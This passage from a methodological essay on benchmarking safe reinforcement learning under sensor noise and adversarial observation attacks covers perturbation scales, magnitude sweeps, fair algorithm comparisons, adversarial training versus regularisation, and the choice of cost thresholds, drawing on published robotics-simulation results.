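The remaining option is to define the perturbation's size by its effect on an agreed reference policy. The evaluator increases the noise until the reference policy loses a fixed share of its reward, say 10%, and calls that noise level magnitude 1. Liu and colleagues already use ordinary PPO-Lagrangian as a reference for a related purpose, excluding from their safety ranking any policy whose clean reward is below 30% of PPO-Lagrangian's. On Ant-Circle, this excluded a policy that had zero cost under every attack in their main comparison but earned a reward of 0.65, compared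 with 187 for the reference.

Results from GS and colleagues for a TRPO-Lagrangian policy on Safety-Gymnasium's Ant Velocity task can illustrate the calculation. The policy's mean reward was 2,881 without perturbation. Under their attack on the observations alone, it fell to 2,790 with a bound of 0.03 and 2,539 with a bound of 0.06. Linear interpolation between these two points puts a 10% loss of reward at a bound of about 0.054. The mean cost rose from 29.8 to 37.2 and then to 48.8, so perturbations of this size raised the cost substantially while the robot could still do its task.

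In a real benchmark, random noise is a better basis for setting the perturbation scale than an attack, because some attacks raise reward. The reference policy should also have published weights and not be one of the policies being compared, because otherwise the scale would change whenever someone retrained it.

Rewards have no natural zero, so the meaning of a "10%" loss depends on the baseline. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step for staying upright, so that standing still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 and running earns 3,000. If the running robot's reward drops to 2,000, it has lost 33% of its total but half of what running added. Subtracting the reward for doing nothing, here 1,000, before calculating the percentage avoids this problem.

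This anchor makes tasks comparable in difficulty, but a robot builder can't use it to judge whether the errors are realistic. It also depends on the reference policy's weaknesses. If a data sheet or estimator log exists, the evaluator can use the physical scale for the tests and mark the reference policy's 10% point on the plot.

### Why one magnitude is not enough

A policy can look robust at one perturbation size and fail at a larger one. On Car-Run, Fan and colleagues found that their attack caused no cost in policies trained with FOCOPS at bounds up to 0.10, but costs between 29 and 68 at 0.20. The ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policy had costs of 1.9, 58.5 and 256.6 at bounds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. An evaluator would have seen little difference between the algorithms from tests at 0.05 alone, and would have concluded from tests at 0.10 alone that FOCOPS was immune to the attack.

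Rankings can also reverse as the noise grows. In the CarGoal task of GS and colleagues, PPO exceeded a total cost of 100 in 19.5% of clean episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 3.7%. With Gaussian observation noise of 0.05, the figures were 14.6% and 18.5%. They took no measurements between 0 and 0.05, so the exact noise level at which the ranking reversed is unknown. By 0.05, PPO was already failing the task in 70% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 83%.

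Their Ant Velocity results show what happens when the smallest noise is already too large. These are the shares of episodes in which the total cost exceeded 100:

| Algorithm | No noise | Gaussian noise of 0.05 on the observations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 97.5% | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 79.7% | 0% |
| TRPO | 99.8% | 0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0% | 0% |

With noise, the two algorithms that ignore cost looked as safe as the two that limit it, because the robots had largely stopped running and so rarely broke the speed limit. At a noise level of 0.05, the mean reward of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy fell from 2,863 to −52, and its mean cost fell from 29.7 to 2.6. Doubling the noise to 0.10 lowered the reward only to −56, so adding noise after a policy has already failed at the task gives no more information about safety.

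Total cost can therefore rise and then fall as the magnitude grows. On Drone-Circle, the attack by Fan and colleagues caused mean costs of 27.2 at a bound of 0.01, 54.8 at 0.05 and 43.2 at 0.10. Between bounds of 0.01 and 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, so the drone wasn't getting safer, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Their main plot for this task stops at 0.05, where the total cost is still rising.

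A sweep should start at zero and continue until the reference policy clearly fails, for instance by losing half its reward. Doubling the magnitude at each level covers a wide range with few levels. A short pilot run with the reference policy shows where to start doubling, and at least three levels should fall before failure. Running the 22 perturbed conditions in the minimum set above at six magnitudes, plus clean evaluation, would take about 10 million simulator steps for five policies, or half of what Liu and colleagues used to train their five Car-Circle policies.

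### Summarising the curve

The most useful single number is probably the largest magnitude that a policy tolerates,

$$k^* = \max\{k : J_c(k') \le d \ \text{ for every tested } k' \le k\},$$

where $J_c(k')$ is the mean cost at magnitude $k'$ and $d$ is the cost threshold. The condition on all smaller magnitudes is necessary because the curve can come back down. Without it, the ant that had stopped running would count as tolerating any amount of noise.

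With the threshold of 5 that Liu and colleagues use, the ordinary Car-Run policy tolerates the attack at 0.05 but not at 0.10, and the FOCOPS policies tolerate it at 0.10 but not at 0.20. These results are best reported as intervals, because a more exact figure would require interpolating between two distant points. The FOCOPS policies also drove more slowly, with clean returns of 721 to 794 compared with 853 for the ordinary policy, so the evaluator should report reward next to $k^*$.

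Alternatively, the average cost over the sweep uses every measurement and doesn't depend on $d$. But it depends on where the sweep ends and how the levels are spaced, and a few levels beyond task failure can make a fragile policy look good. It is only worth reporting over a range that the evaluator fixed before the comparison. In any case, the report should include the full reward and cost curves, as in the paper by Liu and colleagues.

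### Readings that no physical state could produce

Independent errors can make readings inconsistent with each other. Noise usually moves a compass reading $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ off the unit circle. A position may jump while the speed reading stays at zero, or a joint angle may exceed the joint's limit.

A policy that fails on impossible readings may never fail in use, because correctly computed directions always lie on the unit circle and a simple check could reject an impossible joint angle. But broken sensors do produce impossible readings, and a policy without such checks will act on them. Impossible readings therefore belong in tests of dropouts and other faults, but they can distort a test of ordinary noise.

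For ordinary noise, the evaluator can perturb the underlying quantity and then recompute the readings. Adding a random angle $\delta$ to the heading $\theta$ gives $(\cos(\theta+\delta), \sin(\theta+\delta))$, which is always a valid direction. Likewise, shifting the robot's estimated position by 5 centimetres and recomputing every distance gives consistent errors. This takes more programming than adding noise directly to the readings, but it makes their errors correlated, which is usually more realistic.

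*Clipping*, which moves any reading outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, is simpler. Fan and colleagues clip both their attack and the matching random noise in MetaDrive, which keeps that comparison fair. But clipping changes the mean and spread of the noise. If a lidar reads 0, its lower limit, when nothing is near, and the added noise is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, clipping sets half the readings to exactly 0 and leaves the others positive. The average error rises from 0 to 0.0125, and the standard deviation falls from 0.029 to 0.016. Empty space then looks slightly occupied on average, which could make a robot more cautious. The evaluator should measure the errors after clipping and report their mean and standard deviation for each sensor.

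Sensor noise shouldn't be added to readings that are exact, such as a robot's last action, a step counter or goal coordinates that an operator typed in. Fan and colleagues perturb every reading, which suits modeling an attacker who has broken into the software but not testing sensor noise.

The direction to the goal is harder to classify. If the robot knows the goal's position from a map, that position may be exact, but the robot still computes the direction using estimates of its own position and heading. The benchmark should then calculate the error in the direction from the errors in those estimates, without adding separate noise. If the robot has to find the goal with a camera, the benchmark should also include perception errors.

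In a navigation task, noise on the goal direction makes the robot wander, while noise on the hazard readings makes it drive into hazards. Both can raise the cost, so a higher cost alone doesn't show which kind of noise caused it. Running the test once with exact goal readings and once with noisy ones would separate the two effects.

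## What must be held equal when algorithms are compared?

A comparison of two algorithms under the same perturbation at the same magnitude can still be unfair, because one of them may have been trained with that perturbation. Published results mix three kinds of experiment that differ in this respect.

### Three experiments that answer different questions

A *clean-trained test* trains every policy on exact observations, then perturbs them during evaluation. It measures how much each policy's safety depends on accurate sensors, which matters to anyone who plans to put an ordinary simulator-trained controller on a robot. It doesn't show which algorithm would do best if all of them were trained with noise.

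A *matched test* uses the same perturbation in training and testing. During training, a Lagrangian method measures the cost under perturbation and raises the penalty on that cost until the policy keeps enough margin. The test shows whether an algorithm can find a safe policy when the designer knows the errors beforehand. Gu and colleagues' experiment with CRPO and PCRPO was a matched test.

A *crossed test* trains an agent under one perturbation and tests it under another that differs in kind or size. It shows whether the agent's protection extends to errors the designer didn't plan for. The result depends on which perturbations are paired, so a single crossed test is weak evidence.

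Adversarial training, in which the policy practises under attack, illustrates the difference. Liu and colleagues trained policies against the maximum-cost attack (MC) and tested them under both MC and the maximum-reward attack (MR), always with the same bound $\epsilon$. The mean costs were:

| Task | Matched test (MC) | Crossed test (MR) |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 | 13.5 |
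| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 | 9.0 |

With a threshold of $d = 5$, these policies pass the matched test on all six tasks but fail the crossed test on five, though only narrowly on Ant-Run. Passing a test against an ideal maximum-cost attack would have ruled out such failures, but the attack available in practice was too weak to do so.

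Which method performs best can also depend on the test. Xu and colleagues compared their own method, which trains a network to estimate the worst cost that linked errors could produce, with adversarial training against MC. On Ball-Circle, their method had a lower cost under linked errors (3.8 versus 25.3) but a higher cost under MC (15.6 versus 8.6). The ranking reversed in the same way on all four tasks, although some gaps were small and the Ball-Run figures include one of the suspect values mentioned earlier.

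### What must match during training

A defence should be compared with the same base algorithm without the defence. On Car-Run, undefended FOCOPS had 85% lower cost under MC than undefended PPO-Lagrangian, so comparing defended FOCOPS with plain PPO-Lagrangian would credit the defence with a reduction that came from the change of algorithm. Adversarial training still reduced the cost from 27 to 0.45 compared with undefended FOCOPS.

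Every method should get the same number of environment steps, but this doesn't equalise computation. Adversarial training has to search for a false reading at each step. Liu and colleagues report that a search takes up to about 10 milliseconds, so the 4 million steps for one Car-Circle policy could add 11 hours if the searches ran one at a time. Evaluators should therefore report steps and computing time separately. Liu and colleagues also raise $\epsilon$ linearly during training, so a run that stops early may never reach the full perturbation.

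Equal *tuning effort* is harder to arrange. In the sweeps by Tomilin and colleagues, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed near the threshold under most settings, but reward depended strongly on hyperparameters unrelated to safety, such as PPO's clip setting, which reversed a ranking on the Push task. Liu and colleagues sensibly gave all their PPO-Lagrangian variants the same hyperparameters, but settings that suit one method may handicap another. A better rule is to give each method the same number of tuning runs and to tune on a perturbation that doesn't appear in the final test.

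Network size is easy to match, but memory needs more care because a policy that receives past observations can average out some of the noise. Either every algorithm should get the same history, or the report should rank algorithms with and without past observations separately. The wrapper should perturb each reading once, when it arrives, and keep that value unchanged. If it drew new errors for old readings at every step, the mistakes in successive actions would cancel more easily, which would help the policy. Letting an attacker rewrite old readings would help the attacker instead.

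Finally, all methods should have the same *knowledge of the test magnitude*. Liu and colleagues trained their defended policies at exactly the $\epsilon$ they used for testing, which real designers rarely know. The undefended policies could have used this number too, but didn't. If speed readings can be wrong by 0.05, a designer can train an ordinary algorithm with the speed limit lowered by 0.05. Their comparison has no such baseline, so it can't show how much adversarial training adds to this precaution. Testing below, at and above the training magnitude would also show how a wrong guess affects the results.

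### What must match during testing

The evaluator should freeze each policy's *normalisation statistics* (the running mean and standard deviation of each reading) at the end of training and store them with the network weights. If they keep updating during the test, a constant bias gradually enters the mean and the rescaling subtracts it, so the fault disappears without the policy having coped with it. How fast this happens depends on how the code computes the average. A plain average over 4 million training steps moves by only about 0.4% of the bias in 50 episodes of 300 steps, while an average over recent readings could absorb the whole bias within an episode. Updating also makes a result depend on which tests ran before it. Each policy should keep its own statistics, since a policy that trained with noise will have recorded a wider spread.

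With Gaussian policies like those of Liu and colleagues, an evaluator can either sample an action or always take the mean action. During training, the limit $d$ applies to the cost of sampled actions. Mean actions leave out the random exploration and will often have a lower cost, which might partly explain why costs in the clean results are below $d$. Liu and colleagues don't report which they used. Either is acceptable if it is the same for every method, because methods can finish training with different amounts of randomness. The evaluator should favour whichever the robot would use.

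The *checkpoint rule* matters because the cost of a Lagrangian method can swing during training. Suppose ten saved versions of a policy each have a true cost of 9 under noise, and the measured costs have a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 4.4, which would pass a threshold of 5. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this selection bias by scoring the final policy. Choosing the best checkpoint is also fair if every method has the same number of candidates and the evaluator reruns the chosen checkpoint on new episodes.

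### Two ways to defend a policy

Adversarial training, as Liu and colleagues implement it, repeats three steps:

1. The policy runs in the simulator while an attack replaces each reading.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using the rewards and costs from those attacked episodes.
3. The attack's critics learn from the same episodes, and $\epsilon$ increases slightly.

The alternative, *state-adversarial regularisation*, collects episodes with exact readings. For each state $s$ in them, an attack finds a false reading $\tilde{s}$, and training adds a penalty to the loss:

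$$\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\big].$$

The penalty is small when the policy acts similarly on the true and false readings, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Only the second term receives gradients, so the policy learns to act at $\tilde{s}$ as it already does at $s$. The original version uses the action-difference attack (MAD) to find $\tilde{s}$, and Liu and colleagues added versions that use MC and MR.

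Adversarial training applies the threshold $d$ to the cost under attack, whereas regularisation applies it only to the clean cost, so its constraint does not push the policy away from the safety line. These are the mean costs on Car-Circle, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ in both training and testing, five seeds and 50 episodes per policy. AMAD is the adaptive version of MAD.

| Training | Clean reward | Clean | Random | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
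|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sensors | 447 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Random noise | 430 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 103.5 | 41.9 | 70.9 | 95.2 |
| Regularised, MAD | 436 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 126.3 | 94.2 |
| Regularised, MC | 439 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| Regularised, MR | 420 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Adversarial, MC | 270 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
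| Adversarial, MR | 275 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Adversarial training against MR was the only method that kept the mean cost below 5 in every column. The policies regularised with MC and MR had almost no cost under random noise, MAD and AMAD and kept nearly all of their reward, so an evaluator who ran only those three tests would have preferred them. Under the two critic-based attacks, however, their costs were between 84 and 99.

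However, adversarial training lowered the clean reward by about 40% on Car-Circle, and by between 10% (Car-Run) and 56% (Drone-Circle) on the other tasks. Liu and colleagues describe the rewards as high in most tasks, which seems generous for the Circle tasks.

Cautious driving that lowers reward can't alone explain why these policies were safe, at least for FOCOPS on Car-Circle, where two versions had almost the same clean reward. The undefended version had a clean reward of 304 and costs of 31.3 under MC and 48.9 under MR. The version trained adversarially against MR had a clean reward of 306 and costs of 1.6 under MC and 0.8 under MR.

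The comparison is less fair to regularisation than it looks, because the table reports results at only one value of $\beta$, which the published hyperparameters omit. A very small $\beta$ leaves the ordinary policy unchanged, and a very large one produces a policy that hardly reacts to its readings. Sweeping $\beta$ for regularisation and the training $\epsilon$ for the other defence would allow a comparison at equal clean reward. Regularisation with MR also failed to learn the task in three of the six environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that the MR attack finds readings at which the policy would earn more, and that the penalty then pulls the policy back towards less rewarding actions.

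### A second test with nearly the opposite result

Fan and colleagues attacked policies that Liu and colleagues had released, using the attack they built from recorded demonstrations. With $\epsilon = 0.10$ and 50 episodes per policy, the mean costs were:

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sensors | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
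| Regularised, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularised, MC | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, MR | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded (return near zero) |
| Adversarial, MC | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, MR | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |

On CarCircle, adversarial training now looks only moderately useful, and regularisation with MC looks excellent. But three things changed between the two studies. The attack was different. If the released policies trained at the magnitudes in Liu and colleagues' paper, the test magnitude was twice the training magnitude for the car and four times for the drone. And each method had one checkpoint per task instead of five training seeds. For CarCircle, the published results fill two opposite corners of a square:

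| | Critic-based attacks (MC, MR) | Demonstration-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Adversarial 1.4 to 9.0; regularised with MC 88 to 91 | No figures in the table |
| $\epsilon = 0.10$ | Not tested | Adversarial 65 to 67; regularised with MC 0.8 |

Moving between those corners changes the attack and the magnitude together, so the figures can't separate their effects. (Fan and colleagues ran the defence study at 0.05 and 0.20 too, but their table gives only 0.10.)

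A larger bound can't make an ideal attacker less harmful, because every false reading within 0.05 of the truth is also within 0.10. The remaining possible explanations for the regularised policy's low cost are the attack and the checkpoint.

A lucky checkpoint is also an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of 91.1 under MC for this method, with a standard deviation of 16.8 over episodes and seeds. If one of the five policies had a mean cost $D$ below the overall mean, the other four would have to average $D/4$ above it, and those differences alone would give a standard deviation of at least $D/2$. So $D$ can't be much more than 34, and each policy must have had a mean cost of at least 57.

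If the released policy is one of those five, and both studies measure $\epsilon$ in the same units, then some readings within half the tested bound make this policy very unsafe, and the demonstration-based attack didn't find them. Giving that attack the policy's gradients raised the cost from 0.8 to 7.5, already above the threshold of 5. The 0.8 is therefore good evidence that the policy resists one attack, but poor evidence that it is safe at 0.10.

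The high cost of the adversarially trained policies is harder to explain, because all three changes could have raised it. Doubling the magnitude probably isn't enough to make every kind of error dangerous. Under random perturbations of magnitude 0.10, the CarCircle policies trained with attacks or noise had costs between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the undefended policy. But a larger magnitude may matter much more when an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation.

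In the DroneRun column, the attack worked badly on the undefended drone. It did the drone less harm than random noise did, and a version of the attack that used the policy's gradients caused a cost of 267.1, more than any figure in the column. The undefended drone was therefore at least as vulnerable as the others, and its lower cost in the column does not show that adversarial training made the drone less safe.

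Fan and colleagues also report a clean return of 553 on DroneRun with regularised training, compared with 1,137 without a defence, so the regularised drone probably flew about half as fast. It would then have been so far below the speed limit that errors of 0.10 could hardly matter.

Attack strength may also have varied between policies, because the attacker learned new models from each policy's demonstrations. Fan and colleagues found that these models fitted about equally well, but for three of the nine policies trained with attacks or noise, demonstrations from the undefended policy gave a stronger attack at every magnitude than the policy's own demonstrations did.

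### An experiment that would separate the causes

CarCircle is the best place to start because both studies used 300-step episodes there, whereas DroneRun episodes lasted 100 steps in one study and 300 in the other. The evaluator would take the seven training methods in the tables, with five seeds each, and test every policy under four perturbations: MC, MR, the demonstration-based attack, and random errors of exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Each perturbation would be tested at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $0.10$, in the same units, with frozen normalisation statistics and the same rules for choosing actions and checkpoints. The demonstration-based attack should use the same demonstrations against every policy.

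Including clean evaluation, this makes nine conditions. Running each of the 35 policies for 50 episodes per condition would take about 4.7 million simulator steps, compared with 140 million to train them all from scratch.

The empty corners of the square would then settle most of the question:

- If the demonstration-based attack at 0.05 already makes the adversarially trained policies unsafe, the change of attack is enough to explain their failure.
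- If MC and MR make them unsafe at 0.10, the change of magnitude is enough.
- If neither change does so alone but the two together do, the causes interact. An evaluator who varied one factor at a time and never combined them would miss this.
- If policies from the same method differ widely under the same attack and magnitude, the single checkpoints were a poor guide to the methods.

The evaluator could usefully repeat adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.10$ and rerun all the tests. If the new policies stay within $d$ under the demonstration-based attack, the released ones probably failed because they were trained on errors that were too small. If the new policies also fail, adversarial training doesn't protect against that attack even at the right magnitude. The evaluator should report the clean reward with either result, because training against larger errors would probably make the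 car even more cautious.

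## Which cost threshold should be used?

Liu and colleagues evaluated their defended policies against a cost threshold of $d = 5$, while many other evaluations use 25. The choice of threshold can determine which algorithm wins a comparison. It matters more under noise because trained policies are often so close to the threshold that a small rise in cost pushes them over it.

### Where 25 comes from

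Ray and colleagues left the choice of cost threshold in Safety Gym to the system designer, but used 25 in their own experiments. GS and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues later trained policies at the same threshold in Safety-Gymnasium, using OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. CRAX also uses 25 for all its tasks.

Ray and colleagues explain that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold belongs at that point. The right value should therefore depend on the hazard. A single threshold of 25 is unlikely to be the saturation point for all 18 tasks, which have different robots and obstacles, so it is a convention unless someone ties it to a particular hazard.

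In an episode of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a threshold of 25 lets the robot be unsafe 2.5% of the time. In CRAX the episode length varies but the threshold doesn't:

| CRAX task | Steps per episode | 25 steps as a share | Simulated time in 25 steps | Cost of ordinary PPO, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (arm) | 200 | 12.5% | 0.5 s | 84.8 |
| Lift (spider) | 500 | 5% | 1.25 s | 59.5 |
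| Goal (point) | 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.2 s | 100.4 |
| Velocity (humanoid) | 2,000 | 1.25% | 0.375 s | 1,153 |

A policy has to cut the cost of ordinary PPO by three quarters on Goal and by 98% on Velocity to meet a threshold of 25. The step counts are only a rough guide, because some costs in CRAX aren't 0 or 1. In Goal, for example, a step at the edge of a hazard zone has a lower cost than a step at its centre.

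A threshold tied to a hazard is easier to defend. Suppose a motor overheats if it spends more than one second of an episode above its rated speed. With simulator steps of 0.05 seconds, $d$ should be 20. Many simulated robots have no such hazard, in which case the evaluator can set $d$ to the same fraction of the episode's steps in every task and check that each task is still tempting at that value.

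### Training at one threshold and judging at another

The *training threshold* is the cost limit the algorithm trains a policy to meet, and the *judging threshold* is the limit the finished policy must meet to count as safe. They are often equal, but GS and colleagues trained their Lagrangian policies at 25 and judged them at 100, without explaining why.

The training threshold limits the mean cost, while the judging threshold applies to each episode separately. Some gap between them is reasonable, because a policy with a mean cost of 25 will often exceed 25 in single episodes. But the choice of 100 as the judging threshold strongly affects the results. TRPO-Lagrangian had clean mean costs of 28.9 to 29.7 on the three tasks, slightly above its training threshold each time. Judged at 100, it passed on two tasks and narrowly failed on the third.

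PPO-Lagrangian did much worse on Ant Velocity, where its cost exceeded 100 in 79.7% of clean episodes. Its mean cost must therefore have been about 80 or more, over three times the threshold it was trained with, so the choice of evaluation threshold can't explain the result.

GS and colleagues repeated their analysis at eight thresholds from 25 to 1,500, but only for TRPO-Lagrangian, so it doesn't explain the PPO-Lagrangian result either. It does show how much the threshold matters. An episode fails if its cost exceeds the threshold or the robot doesn't complete the task. The table gives a cautious upper estimate of the share of failed episodes, averaged over nine combinations of observation and action perturbation. A policy passes if this estimate is at most 5%.

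| Task and perturbation | $d = 25$ | $d = 50$ | $d = 100$ | $d = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity, attack | 80% | 38% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Ant Velocity, Gaussian | 84% | 71% | 68% | 68% |
| PointGoal, attack | 48% | 20% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| PointGoal, Gaussian | 58% | 46% | 38% | 33% |

Under the attack, the policy fails at a cost threshold of 50 and passes at 100 on both tasks. Under Gaussian noise, it fails at every threshold, mostly because the robot can no longer do its task. Some combinations fail even when the average passes. At a threshold of 100, the ant's average under attack is 3.2%, but two of the nine combinations had estimates above 5%.

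The most likely explanation for the PPO-Lagrangian ant's result is something particular to that training run or its settings. GS and colleagues trained one seed per algorithm. When Tomilin and colleagues trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian on the same task with ten seeds, its mean cost settled around 25. They trained for 2 million steps instead of 10 million, so this isn't an exact replication.

The way the policy chose its actions may also have contributed. If the test used mean actions, the ant would have moved without its usual exploration noise and might have run faster than in training. Adding Gaussian noise of 0.05 to the actions reduced the share of episodes above 100 from 79.7% to 47.4%, but task failures rose from 2% to 25%, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

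The training and evaluation thresholds can also differ by accident. In CRAX, the Lagrangian methods use a per-step limit of $d/T$, where $T$ is the full episode length. For the humanoid in the Velocity task, this is $25/2{,}000 = 0.0125$. If the humanoid typically falls after 1,000 steps, training holds its episode cost to about 12.5, while the final evaluation allows 25. This might partly explain why PPO-Lagrangian's costs on that task were only 12.0 to 14.5. An evaluator should publish both thresholds and state what each limits.

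### Verdicts that depend on a small overshoot

Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the constraint below every policy that satisfies it. This makes sense for a firm safety requirement, but many algorithms deliberately aim for the threshold and end up just above or just below it. The mean costs that Tomilin and colleagues report for 24 CRAX tasks show how many verdicts would change if the judging threshold were 27 instead of 25:

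| Algorithm | Safe tasks at 25 | Safe tasks at 27 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 |
| PPO-PID | 19 | 24 |
| P3O | 17 | 21 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 |

Twenty of the 27 violations by these five algorithms disappear. PPO-PID moves from third place to joint first. The counts for PPO, PPO-Cost and PPO-Sauté don't change, because their violations were much larger.

Training every algorithm with a threshold slightly below the one used for judging, such as 20 instead of 25, would avoid most of these marginal verdicts and leave a little room for noise. The gap has to be the same for all algorithms.

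### More robust, or only more cautious?

Suppose policies A and B have these results:

| Policy | Clean cost | Cost under noise | Reward under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 40 | 95 |
| B | 10 | 22 | 80 |

With a threshold of 25, both policies are safe with exact sensors, but only B is safe under noise, so B wins. With a threshold of 50, both are safe under noise, and A wins because it earns more reward.

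Which policy looks more robust depends on whether the increase in cost is measured in absolute or relative terms. A's cost rose by 16 and B's by 12, which favours B, but these are increases of 67% for A and 120% for B, which favours A.

B may just be more cautious, in which case A's algorithm could get the same protection from a lower training threshold. To find out, the evaluator can retrain A's algorithm with lower thresholds until its clean cost is also 10. If its cost under noise is then about 22, B's advantage came from caution. If it is 30, B's algorithm performs better under noise at the same clean cost. The evaluator should also compare rewards, since one algorithm may give up much more reward to reach a clean cost of 10.

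Matching two policies by clean cost works poorly when both costs are close to zero, as in Car-Run, because the costs don't show how near each robot came to the limit. It is then better to match them by clean reward or logged distance from the limit.

A fuller version of this test trains every algorithm at several thresholds, such as 5, 10, 25 and 50, and runs all the policies under the same noise. The evaluator then plots each algorithm's reward against its cost under that noise, with one point per training threshold. An algorithm with a higher curve earns more reward at the same cost. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold, and readers can use the plot to see where it changes and compare the algorithms at the threshold they care about.

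Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with exact sensors at cost thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. The policies adapted to the threshold on every task. Reward fell substantially more when the threshold was tightened from 25 to 15 than it rose when the threshold was loosened from 25 to 35.

Theory predicts this pattern for optimal policies. Let $R^*(d)$ be the best expected return at threshold $d$. By the earlier coin-toss argument, an even mix of the best policies for 15 and 35 has an expected cost of at most 25, so

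$$R^*(25) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R^*(15) + R^*(35)\big].$$

Rearranging gives $R^*(25) - R^*(15) \ge R^*(35) - R^*(25)$, so each further cut of 10 in the threshold reduces reward by at least as much as the one before. A margin against noise therefore sacrifices the least reward when the threshold is loose.

The CRAX sweep covers only one algorithm and no noise, so it can't separate robustness from caution. Extending it would take little time on a fast simulator. On the Reach task, Tomilin and colleagues completed a 500-million-step run of ordinary PPO in 13 minutes. At that speed, training one algorithm with five seeds at each of four thresholds would take a little over four hours.

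### A threshold of zero

For some hazards, such as hitting a person, zero seems to be the only acceptable threshold, but several algorithms aren't designed for a threshold of zero. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on its cost penalty in proportion to $J_c - d$, where $J_c$ is the policy's mean cost and $d$ is the threshold. Since costs are never negative, the weight can't fall when $d = 0$. Every accident during training raises it permanently, so the policy may become too cautious to do its task.

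Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, compare safe algorithms built on the same trust-region method. One of them, TRPO-IPO, adds a barrier term to the objective,

$$\frac{\log(d - J_c)}{t},$$

where $t$ is a positive setting. The term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the threshold. With $d = 0$ it is undefined for every policy, because $d - J_c$ is never positive. Zhao and colleagues also point out that neither TRPO-IPO nor TRPO-Lagrangian guarantees that the policy will meet the constraint, whatever the threshold. CPO does have a theoretical guarantee, but it limits the size of a violation and doesn't rule violations out.

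An algorithm can also reach a cost near zero by not doing the task. In one CRAX setting, PPO-Sauté had a cost of 0.2 on Point Goal but a reward of −0.6. PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 34.5 on the same task and a cost of 24.5.

Sensor noise makes a cost threshold of zero even harder to meet. Gaussian errors have no maximum size, so a robot that has to pass close to hazards will occasionally enter one. If nearly every policy fails at the smallest noise level, that threshold no longer distinguishes the algorithms. The evaluator can instead train all of them at the same small positive threshold and report how often each policy has any violation.

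### Should the threshold be relaxed under noise?

The cost threshold could be relaxed because noisy readings may make it impossible for any memoryless policy to meet the original one. Also, a policy whose cost is right at the threshold after training with exact sensors will fail if noise raises that cost at all, so the evaluator learns little from its failure.

The argument against raising the threshold with the noise is that poor sensors don't make the hazard less dangerous. The motor in the earlier example overheats after a second above its rated speed, whether or not the speed reading was correct. With a higher threshold, a robot with worse sensors could do more damage and still count as safe.

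For claims about safety, the arguments against raising the cost threshold $d$ under observation noise are stronger than those for it. If every policy exceeds $d$, the evaluator can report that none was safe and still compare their costs at equal reward. If policies trained with the noise also exceed $d$, the robot may need better sensors or a slower task, which is useful to know. A designer who wants a policy to pass under noise can lower the threshold used in training without changing the one used in evaluation.

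Relaxing the threshold can do harm even when the original number was only a convention. The new number would be just as arbitrary, and the evaluator would have had another chance to choose the threshold.

The evaluator should therefore fix the judging threshold before seeing any results. In the invented example, someone who had seen the table could choose 25 to make B win or 50 to make A win. In GS and colleagues' results, TRPO-Lagrangian under attack fails at a threshold of 50 and passes at 100 on Ant Velocity and PointGoal. Nothing suggests that they chose 100 to get a particular result, but readers can't rule that out when a paper doesn't explain its threshold.

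Before the first noisy test, the evaluator should write down the training thresholds, the judging threshold and the reason for each. Results at other thresholds are still worth publishing as a sensitivity analysis if they cover every algorithm compared.

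## How many seeds and episodes are needed?

A mean cost of 27 against a threshold of 25 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the mean would change if someone repeated the experiment. It would change because each training seed produces a different policy, and because each policy's cost varies between evaluation episodes. Running more episodes reduces only the uncertainty from the variation between episodes, so an evaluator with spare computing time should usually train more policies.

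### Two levels of chance

Suppose an evaluator trains $S$ policies, each with its own seed, and tests each one for $E$ episodes. Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true mean costs, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation of one policy's cost between episodes. The variance of the overall mean cost is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{C}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S\,E}.$$

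With invented values of $\sigma_{\text{seed}} = 10$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}} = 20$, the standard errors are:

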